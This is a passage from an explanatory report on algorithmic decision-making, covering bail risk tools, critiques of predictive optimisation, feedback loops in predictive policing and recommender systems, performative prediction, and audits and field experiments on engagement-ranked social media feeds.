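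In a policy simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by 42.0 per cent without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, as did the share of African-American and Hispanic people in jail. The results were similar in national data. Judges seemed to do worse than the algorithm partly because they reacted to information that did not predict what defendants would do.

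These are large gains, but they come from a simulation. In a real court, judges might ignore the algorithm or follow it only when it confirmed what they already thought. Human review also fell short at the hospital, where doctors largely failed to correct the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges may care about things the algorithm does not predict, such as racial inequity or particular kinds of crime. Crime records also omit unreported offences. The study's method addresses the missing outcomes of detained people, which is a separate problem from using recorded crime as a proxy.

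### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, define predictive optimisation as the use of machine learning to predict an individual's future and make a decision about that person. They argue that people should presume such systems to be illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise. The definition would cover a college that admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not one that admits everyone above a certain test score or one whose model imitates past admissions officers.

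The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight in detail. These are five of the eight:

| System | What it is meant to predict | Target variable | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Rearrest within two years, or a missed court date | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Mistreatment of a child | Foster care placement, or several referrals, within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
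| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Loan and interest rate |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Risk of suicide | Whether someone judged the person to be at high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Health care costs | Place in a care programme |

Wang and colleagues describe seven flaws, including the mismatch between these targets and what people care about. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, they cite research in which higher bail made people more likely to reoffend, so a court that raised bail for people with high scores could increase the risk it wanted to reduce.

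Models can also fail in places that differ from those in their training data. Some courts used a risk tool in areas where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, and so detained too many people. Some outcomes are hard to predict with any data. The health software company Epic claimed that its sepsis model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but a later study found 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

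The remaining three flaws are unequal performance between groups, people's efforts to game the system, and the lack of a proper way to contest decisions. In the Netherlands, an algorithm wrongly flagged 30,000 parents for welfare fraud, many because of incorrect data, and left families with large debts. Giving everyone a real chance to appeal would have required staff, and saving staff time is one of the main reasons to automate.

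Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems. This supports their claim that the flaws are common, but the eight were chosen for their impact, and partial evidence sometimes meant only that the developer had disclosed too little to tell whether the flaw was present. Finding a flaw also doesn't always reveal how much harm it does. A care programme with a somewhat inaccurate score may still help more sick patients than one that admits whoever asks first.

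They are more persuasive about when a prediction is enough. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) had argued that some policy decisions need only a prediction, in the way that someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know if it will rain. They divide the effect of a decision on its overall payoff into two parts:

effect on payoff = direct effect, given the outcome + (value of the outcome × effect of the decision on the outcome)

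Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather, so the second part is zero. Wang and colleagues reply that few real decisions are like this, and that they found none where a prediction alone was enough to identify the best action. Bail conditions can change what a defendant does, and a tutor can change whether a student drops out. Ranking students by their chance of dropping out may therefore send help to students who will drop out anyway, when others would have benefited more.

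The proposed remedy is to make developers answer a list of questions about these flaws before anyone uses their system. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) offers similar questions about whether the predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. Under either approach, the right decision may be not to build the model.

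### Human decisions also rest on proxies

If a court or hospital rejects a predictive model, someone still has to decide who goes free or gets extra care. A judge may treat a defendant's manner as a sign of danger, and an employer may treat a confident interview as a sign of ability. Nobody writes these proxies down, so they are harder to audit than a column in a database. They are also harder to correct, because Obermeyer's team could change a label and measure the result within months of contacting the manufacturer, but there is no comparable way to retrain large numbers of judges.

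*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* summarises research since the 1950s as showing that statistical models usually predict better than people. But *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, a commercial product that draws on more than 130 variables, was no more accurate than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Wang and colleagues add that simple formulas, which staff can work out by hand, often match machine learning. A court dissatisfied with its judges' predictions could therefore try a short public checklist before buying a secret model.

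Models trained on past decisions don't have to repeat all of the bias in those decisions. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* uses a mathematical model of biased decision makers to show that their inconsistency can help. An interviewer who is biased against certain applicants but sometimes hires them anyway gives the company a record of how well they do the job. A model can learn from those cases that the interviewer was wrong. If the interviewer never hired such applicants, there would be no labels for them. The paper concludes that algorithms will more plausibly reduce bias than eliminate it, because eliminating it requires extreme conditions.

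Much of the disagreement comes from what each side compares the systems with. Wang and colleagues compare them with developers' promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, while the bail study compares an algorithm with the judges who now make the decisions. A system could fall short of its developer's promises and still do better than the judges, and a court would then have reason to use it while rejecting the developer's claims.

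Wang and colleagues are right to put the burden of proof on developers, who have the data and choose the target. The case for doing so is strongest where a mistake can cost someone their freedom and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. It is weaker for a programme that offers extra help and can check its scores against blood tests. But existing practice should meet the same standard. If a county asks a vendor how many of the people its tool would release miss a court date, it should also ask how many miss one when its judges release the same number of people.

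## After release: feedback, adaptation and changing data

A county can compare a risk tool's performance with its judges' on past cases, but the results can stop applying once the tool is in use. The tool's recommendations may affect which new cases enter the records, people may change their behaviour in response to it, and conditions may change for unrelated reasons. A model can keep predicting its target well while the target becomes a worse guide to the outcome of interest, and a team that monitors only accuracy can miss this.

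### Police patrols and the crimes they find

A feedback loop occurs when a model's outputs change the data on which it is next trained. Researchers have studied this closely in predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. The American company PredPol adapted a model of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an explanation that the method suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere and detect an earthquake wherever it happens. Police, however, are more likely to record a crime in a place they already patrol.

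Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived from a national health survey and a simulated population matching the city's residents. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. Lum and Isaac conclude that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

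That result came from the existing records, without any feedback. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to the next day's data. The algorithm's predictions for the targeted places then rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that drug use was a useful test because surveys measured it independently, and that the feedback result doesn't depend on where drug users live. The result assumes that extra patrols find extra crime, which the simulation didn't test.

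*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how far such a loop could go. In its simplest model, an officer chooses which of two areas to patrol each day by drawing a ball from an urn. The balls represent recorded crimes, with one colour for each area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run division of patrols depends on chance and the starting records, so the system never learns that the rates are equal. When the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the higher rate.

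In a simplified model, a police department starts with equal patrols in two areas and then divides them each month in proportion to the crimes that last month's patrols found. If the second area has 10 per cent more crime, the ratio of its patrols to the first area's grows by a factor of 1.1 every month. The second area's share of patrols is 52.4 per cent after one month, which matches its share of crime, but it reaches 72 per cent after ten months and 99 per cent after fifty.

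The error comes from counting crimes instead of crimes per patrol. Ensign and colleagues correct it by discarding some records, which serves the same purpose as inverse propensity weighting. If police go to one area 90 per cent of the time, the department discards its records of 90 per cent of the crimes they find there and 10 per cent of those they find in the other area. In a simulation with Oakland data, the uncorrected urn sent every patrol to the busier of two areas, which had 57 per cent of the crime, while the corrected urn settled near the right share. The method wastes data, though. With a 90–10 split of patrols and equal crime rates, the department would discard its records of 82 per cent of the crimes its officers found.

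Calls from residents also weaken the loop, because they don't depend on patrols. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, if calls and police discoveries count equally, the second area in the 10 and 11 per cent example gets 53.6 per cent of patrols instead of all of them. This assumes residents of both areas report crimes equally often. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with simulated crimes in Bogotá, models predicted too few hot spots in districts whose victims reported less.

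Hot-spot policing, an older alternative that uses simpler statistics to send officers where past crime was high, has similar problems. Semsar and colleagues compared it with predictive policing in a simulation of 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive policing was more accurate and, on average, less biased, but its bias grew faster and might eventually have exceeded that of hot-spot policing. In some cases both methods moved patrols towards White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias can differ between cities.

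Evidence from real patrols is limited. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders ran a trial in Los Angeles and found that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. But Lum and Isaac note that analysts often use the same records as the software, so both could have the same bias. Semsar and colleagues add that the trial did not examine where patrols became concentrated after the software had been in use for a long time.

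A police department that checks its predictions only against new crime records may not notice a feedback loop, since patrols will keep finding crime where the model sends them. It could instead track each area's share of patrols, crimes found per patrol and calls from residents. If patrols become more concentrated while the other two measures stay the same, the model's output probably reflects patrol patterns it helped create.

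### Popular items in recommendations

Recommendation systems can create a similar loop. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how exposure shapes behaviour, which shapes the training data and then future exposure, so that popular items become more dominant and others stay obscure. A system that predicts clicks per showing avoids the policing model's counting error, but it can still drop an item too early. Suppose a new article has a true click-through rate of 10 per cent, and the site drops any article whose rate over its first 20 showings is below 8 per cent. The article has a 39 per cent chance of getting no clicks or only one, in which case the site drops it and collects no further data that could correct the estimate.

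Popularity can also reflect quality, in which case the feedback loop brings good items to more people. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of 24 studies, notes that it is difficult to tell whether an item became popular because it was good or because the system promoted it.

In simulations, the feedback loop usually increases concentration. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that the loop generally concentrated purchases on a small set of items, but describes the wider evidence as sparse and often contradictory. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, suggest that some of the disagreement comes from how researchers make the comparison. They used Amazon purchase records and Last.fm listening records to simulate users who sometimes followed recommendations and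 sometimes chose for themselves, while the recommender was regularly retrained.

When Barlacchi and colleagues held constant how often simulated users followed recommendations, each user's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender they tried. At the end of the simulations, however, users who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied consumption than those who followed them less. The simulated users' independent choices may have contributed to the decline, because 80 per cent of the items they considered were either popular or ones they had chosen before.

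An experiment at Netflix found less concentration of consumption. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, studied 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the original recommendation system, while the other received every update. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of each title's share. Four titles with equal shares score 0.25, while shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent score 0.52.

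| Measure | Effect of the updates |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Number of different titles played | +1.2% |

The most popular 5 per cent of titles lost some of their share, mostly to moderately popular ones, while the share of the least popular half hardly changed. Aridor and colleagues suggest that recommenders default to popular titles when they have little data about the others, and that better algorithms can make good matches with less data. The least popular titles still have too little data, or too small an audience, to benefit much.

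All six researchers worked at Netflix. Because both groups had recommendations, the test doesn't isolate the feedback loop or show whether viewing would be more or less concentrated without recommendations. It does show that concentration need not keep rising as a recommender improves.

### Retraining on outcomes the model has influenced

A recommendation can also change how people respond to an item. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

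The usual response to such changes is to retrain the model on new data. Suppose a platform promotes videos with high predicted watch times, and the average watch time in minutes is

1 + 0.5 × the platform's prediction

With squared loss, each retraining sets the new prediction equal to this average. Starting from a prediction of zero, the platform predicts 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The predictions approach 2, and the remaining distance halves each time. A prediction of 2 would not change, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point, where retraining the model on the data it has produced leaves it the same.

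If the factor is 1.5 instead of 0.5, the predictions are 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and they keep growing. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear and sends so many drivers there that it jams. With a factor of −1, the predictions alternate between 1 and 0.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

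Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises from its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. For squared loss in the watch-time example, γ and β are both 2, so the factor must be below 1. If ε is too large, retraining can fail to converge. A later survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), collects similar results for other settings, including ones where several models retrain at the same time.

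At a stable point, monitoring may not detect a problem, because the platform predicts two minutes and viewers watch for two minutes, even though half of that time comes from the promotion. Stability also doesn't make watch time a good target.

Retraining also doesn't always find the model with the lowest loss. Here is one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, with invented numbers. Without the platform's influence, 70 per cent of one kind of viewer and 30 per cent of another would play a video. The platform's prediction pushes each figure further from 50 per cent, by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50 per cent.

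| Predictions | What viewers do | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% (stable) | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The second pair of predictions is less well calibrated but has a lower loss, because it makes the viewers more predictable. A platform that directly minimised the loss after release would therefore have a reason to steer viewers.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about retraining. If part of an outcome, such as a video's quality, doesn't depend on the model, retraining can end up ranking items by that part even when the model's influence is much stronger. With a factor of 0.5 for every video, a video that would get 1.2 minutes without promotion settles at 2.4 and stays ahead of the one that settles at 2.

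The order can change if promotion affects some videos more than others. If the weaker video's factor is 0.6, that video settles at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 minutes and overtakes the better one. Hardt's main results also assume enough data to learn the average outcome for every kind of item, so they don't apply to an article that the site has stopped showing.

### Publishers and users who respond to the target

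Perdomo and colleagues' theory describes how much the data change but not why. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes other models that start from what people want and how hard it is for them to change. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation, loan applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. This doesn't change whether they repay, so the features become less informative.

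Publishers can respond to a ranking system in the same way, as Facebook's researchers warned when publishers shifted their posts towards outrage. The two headlines from the start of this report show what a site might see. Headlines like A get clicks on 10 per cent of showings and finished reads on 2 per cent, while headlines like B get 6 and 3.6 per cent. If the site ranks by clicks, writers may gradually switch to style A:

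| Headlines in style A | Click-through rate | Finished reads per 100 showings | Share of clickers who finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7% | 3.2 | 46% |
| 50% | 8% | 2.8 | 35% |
| 75% | 9% | 2.4 | 27% |

Clicks rise by 29 per cent and finished reads fall by a quarter. The click model stays accurate because readers respond to each style as they always did. The falling share of clickers who finish is the warning sign, so the site needs to monitor how its proxy relates to a second measure, as well as the proxy itself.

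Users also act strategically, sometimes to change what other people see. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence others' feeds. Some TikTok users have organised campaigns to promote books by marginalised authors whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses.

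Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that has limited data and keeps only the strongest patterns in users' ratings. In an invented case, 100 readers give a bestseller a rating of 1, and nine others give a niche book a rating of 1. The strength of each pattern, or singular value, is the square root of the group's size, so it is 10 for the bestseller and 3 for the niche book. If the system drops patterns weaker than 4, it will recommend the bestseller to all 109 readers.

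If 20 of the bestseller's readers also rate the niche book 0.8, the strength of the second pattern rises to about 4.3, so the system keeps that pattern and recommends the niche book to the nine readers who want it. A rating of 0.5 would be too low to do this. A rating above 1 would make the system recommend the niche book to those 20 readers, who prefer the bestseller.

The researchers also tested the idea on reading records from Goodreads, a book-review site. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then simulated a campaign in which 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked popular books added niche titles to their shelves. The simulated campaign significantly improved recommendations for readers of the niche titles and barely affected overall accuracy. Few real campaigns could recruit such a large share of readers.

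In Fedorova and colleagues' model, a platform that values engagement gains from these campaigns because people interact more. A protest against the algorithm would look like a success on the platform's dashboard. Clicks also become harder to interpret as labels, since they may express solidarity instead of interest. People can use similar methods to do harm. In 2016 users of the message board 4chan flooded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from tweets, with offensive messages, and Microsoft suspended its account within a day.

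### Cues that stop working

Data can also change without anyone trying to influence the model. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu from people's searches. It missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic and overestimated flu cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame changes to Google's search suggestions, which began to offer flu-related searches to people who did not have flu. A search for flu symptoms was then weaker evidence of illness than it had been in the training data.

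A model is especially vulnerable to changing data if it relies on a cue that predicts the label in past data but has no lasting connection with it. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Suppose a news site has always put a large photograph on its investigations and on nothing else. Readers click on 10 per cent of the investigations they see and 4 per cent of other stories. The difference comes from the subject, not the photograph. One model predicts clicks from the type of story, and another from whether the story has a large photograph. Their predictions are identical for every past story, so testing them on held-out past stories cannot distinguish between them.

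The site then redesigns its pages and puts a large photograph on every story. The first model still works, but the second now predicts 10 per cent for every story and can no longer rank them. If a fifth of the stories are investigations, the true average is 5.2 per cent, about half what the second model predicts.

This problem is called underspecification. The data and training method allow several models that do equally well on the usual test but would behave differently in new conditions. More data of the same kind would not help. The site's engineers could have found the fault before the redesign by adding photographs to a few ordinary stories and removing them from a few investigations.

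Such failures are often easier to notice than feedback or adaptation, because predictions suddenly stop matching new labels. Engineers can compare predicted and actual click rates each day for each type of story, device and country. An overall average might hide the problem if errors in different groups cancel out. A model that predicts purchases within 90 days could be wrong for three months before anyone can confirm it, because the labels take that long to arrive.

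### Countermeasures and their costs

Randomised exploration shows users some items that the model would not have chosen. Suppose a site's usual picks have a click-through rate of 8 per cent and randomly chosen items average 3 per cent. If 2 per cent of showings went to random items, the site would lose 0.1 clicks per 100 showings, or about 1.25 per cent of its clicks. With a million showings a day and 1,000 items, each item would get 20 random showings a day. After 45 days, the standard error for an item with a 10 per cent click-through rate would be one percentage point, barely enough to distinguish it from an item at 8 per cent.

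Most articles on a news site would be out of date by then. The site could learn faster by exploring only new or uncertain items, but it would lose the random sample of the whole catalogue. Exploration does more harm when mistakes are serious. A random police patrol, for example, may leave another area without officers, and it exposes residents to police attention to collect better data.

The site should also log the probability with which it showed each item. Analysts can then use inverse propensity weighting to estimate how a different ranking would have performed. The site needs to log the probability at the time, because analysts may not be able to reconstruct it after engineers change the model or its weights. The records take up storage and are of little use without randomisation, since weighting can't correct for items the system never shows.

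Holdout groups have drawbacks too. In the Netflix experiment, the group with the frozen system went without the 0.37 per cent rise in viewing. A holdout can also miss effects that reach everyone. If publishers write misleading headlines to suit a new ranking, readers on the old version see those headlines too, so the comparison would understate the harm. A platform could compare whole countries instead of individual users, but there are few of them and they differ in many other ways.

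Teams also need rules for how often to retrain, because frequent retraining keeps a model current but speeds up any feedback loop. Hardt shows how to estimate the loop's strength from two consecutive retrainings. If the predictions go from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, the second change is half the first, so the loop's strength is 0.5 and the platform can calculate, without retraining again, that predictions will settle at 2. This method fails if conditions change at the same time, since growing interest in a video could produce the same three numbers. Showing the video to randomly chosen users can help distinguish growing interest from feedback, because the prediction does not determine who sees it in those showings.

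If the loop is too strong to settle, engineers can add a penalty that keeps predictions small, a technique called regularisation. With a factor of 1.5 and a penalty that halves each new prediction, the formula becomes

new prediction = (1 + 1.5 × old prediction) ÷ 2

The prediction settles at 2 minutes instead of growing forever, but viewers then watch for 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 minutes. The penalised model may still put videos in the right order, but an advertising auction could not use its predictions to calculate bids.

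Developers also choose how much old data to keep. Hardt works out the consequences for language models trained partly on text from earlier versions of themselves. If each new training set contains 10 per cent fresh human text and 90 per cent text from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth each round and halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead keep all earlier training text and add new text in the same proportions each round, the gap shrinks more and more slowly. Each further halving eventually requires the total number of rounds to grow about 1,000-fold, for example from 100 to 100,000.

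Retraining can't repair a target that is no longer useful. On the news site where writers switch to style A, daily retraining would keep the click predictions accurate while finished reads fell by a quarter. The site's rules therefore need to specify who can stop the retraining or change the target, and how far finished reads must fall before they act.

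## What experiments and audits of engagement-ranked feeds have found

A news site can check its own records to see whether finished reads fall as clicks rise, but social networks seldom open their records to outsiders. Researchers studying how engagement-ranked feeds affect people therefore often ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records their feeds. In an audit, researchers compare the posts a ranking algorithm picks with the posts users would otherwise have seen. In a field experiment, they change the feeds of randomly chosen users and measure what those users then do and think. Many of these studies compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

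### Anger and stated preferences on Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. They preregistered the audit, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in Twitter's ranked timeline and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed.

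The users then went through all these tweets in random order and said which emotions each author expressed, which emotions the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to political opponents and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

| Outcome | Ranked compared with chronological, in standard deviations |
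|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that readers felt | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the side they oppose | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

These sizes can be pictured as the distance between two bell curves of equal width. If the curves are 0.47 standard deviations apart, a random draw from the higher one beats a random draw from the lower one about 63 per cent of the time. If they are 0.06 apart, it does so about 52 per cent of the time. Ranking therefore clearly affected how angry the tweets were but barely affected how much people wanted them.

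Twitter's internal tests had already shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. Judged by their behaviour, users preferred it. Their stated preferences, meaning what they said when asked, were only slightly in its favour overall and were against the political tweets it selected. This difference would be expected if people sometimes react on impulse to posts they would rather not see.

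The main finding is fairly secure, because GPT-4, a language model, gave similar results when it judged the tweets in place of the users, and a separate audit by Bouchaud and colleagues also found that Twitter's algorithm picked more emotional tweets than a chronological timeline would. But Twitter's ranked timeline included tweets from accounts that users did not follow, so the comparison combines the effects of reordering tweets and adding strangers' tweets. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they had to judge tweets they might normally have scrolled past. They reported their feelings straight after each tweet, so the audit didn't measure whether the effects lasted.

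Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third timeline for each person. They gave each of the roughly 20 tweets a score of 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. These timelines contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked ones.

However, almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. This pattern would appear if, for example, a Democrat rejected tweets that insulted Democrats but accepted those that insulted Republicans. The new timelines also contained fewer tweets from the other side and did not significantly improve how readers felt about that side.

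When the researchers broke ties between tweets that users wanted equally by choosing the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more tweets from their own side. Both versions of the feed had only about 20 tweets to draw on, half of which Twitter had chosen for engagement. Users might have accepted polite tweets from political opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

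### Users' values and the posts that X promotes

Another way to judge a feed is to compare it with what its users say matters to them in life. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, did this with 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They measured how important 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, were to each user. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each user followed. For each value, the researchers estimated whether posts expressing it were more or less likely to appear in X's ranked "For You" feed.

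They compared these lists using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. For n values, where d is the difference between a value's two ranks, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here is an invented user with four values:

| Value | User's ranking | Ranking by frequency in followed accounts' posts | Ranking by how much the feed promotes it |
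|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Independence | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Tradition | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Status | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The squared differences add up to 2 for the followed accounts and 14 for the feed, so the correlations are 0.8 and −0.4. This person follows accounts that share their values, but the feed then promotes the posts that fit those values least.

The real correlations were weaker but had the same signs. Across all users, the correlation averaged 0.302 for posts from followed accounts, with no difference between the parties, and −0.150 for what the feed promoted. The next table shows the results by party.

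| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the feed promotes | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values the feed promotes, in a repeat study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The feed tended to promote posts about tradition, security and following rules, and to demote posts about caring and dependability. The study covered only posts from followed accounts, so posts from strangers cannot explain the mismatch. The repeat study confirmed the gap between the parties but did not confirm the negative figure for Republicans. The claim that X's algorithm works against its users' values is therefore much better supported for Democrats than for Republicans.

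Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but they also replied to posts they objected to. X's formula had weighted replies far more heavily than likes. If Democrats reply to posts they dislike, the algorithm may show them more such posts, which provoke more replies.

The study did not test this explanation, though it is plausible. About 65 of the 961 likes, reposts and replies that the researchers recorded (6.8 per cent) were replies. The figures for what the feed promotes appear to come from a single calculation across all users. If so, the gap between the parties may exist only because X promotes the same values to everyone and Democrats hold those values less strongly. The most popular posts on X were also closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats', so a feed that favoured popular posts could produce the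 same gap even if each person's own replies did not affect what it showed them.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The two audits describe what feeds contain. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 on whether a ranked feed changes what people believe. X let users choose between its ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without the company's help. They randomly assigned each participant to a feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

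About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others. These are the effects compared with people who kept their original feed, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
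| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All questions on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Affective polarisation is hostility towards the opposing party. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarisation, but switching it on moved people's opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

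Switching the algorithm off had no statistically significant effect on any outcome, although three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment as in the half that switched it on. If switching it off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined measure of opinions would have fallen by about 0.12, which the experiment was precise enough to detect.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained more posts by political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. It also contained about a fifth more conservative posts, but only 3 per cent more liberal posts. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts had risen from about 15 to 24 per cent even in their chronological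 feeds, although this estimate comes from a small group and is imprecise. Turning the algorithm off doesn't restore a person's earlier feed, because they still follow the accounts it led them to.

People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways that made them easier to influence. They were slightly older, better educated and more active on X. Adjusting for such characteristics did not change the results, but the researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

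The experiment tested one platform in one summer, and the effects may depend on the owner's preferences, so it doesn't show that ranking by engagement favours conservatives in general. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership can't be the whole explanation.

### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

In the best-known earlier experiments on ranked feeds, academics working with Meta replaced some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 American election. Gauthier and colleagues recount that these users used the platforms less and saw different political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

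*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment from the same project. It tested the common "echo chamber" theory that feeds polarise people by showing them mostly sources they agree with. For three months, Facebook lowered the ranking of every friend, page and group that shared a participant's political leaning. The 23,377 participants answered surveys about their attitudes before and after the election.

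| Source of posts in the feed | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither like-minded nor opposed | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Politically opposed | 20.7% | 27.9% |

The change had no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, including affective polarisation, extreme views and belief in false claims, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on each. People did not spend significantly less time on Facebook, but they became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw. A model trained on those engagement rates would tend to move such posts back up the feed.

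Meta's staff helped to run the experiments, which is a reason for some caution. But the academics took no payment from Meta, had the final say over the analysis and registered their analysis plan before they had the data. Meta could not block publication.

Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of an effect. Political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what a typical Facebook user saw, and people also hear about politics from television and friends. People's minds may be especially hard to change during a bitter election. The researchers reduced like-minded content but, for ethical reasons, did not test an increase, which might have had a larger effect. They could not measure the effects of earlier years of Facebook use.

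### Moving hostile posts up and down

Other researchers changed the feed based on the content of posts, regardless of who wrote them. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to check political posts on X for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these. A browser extension then reordered each participant's feed as it loaded.

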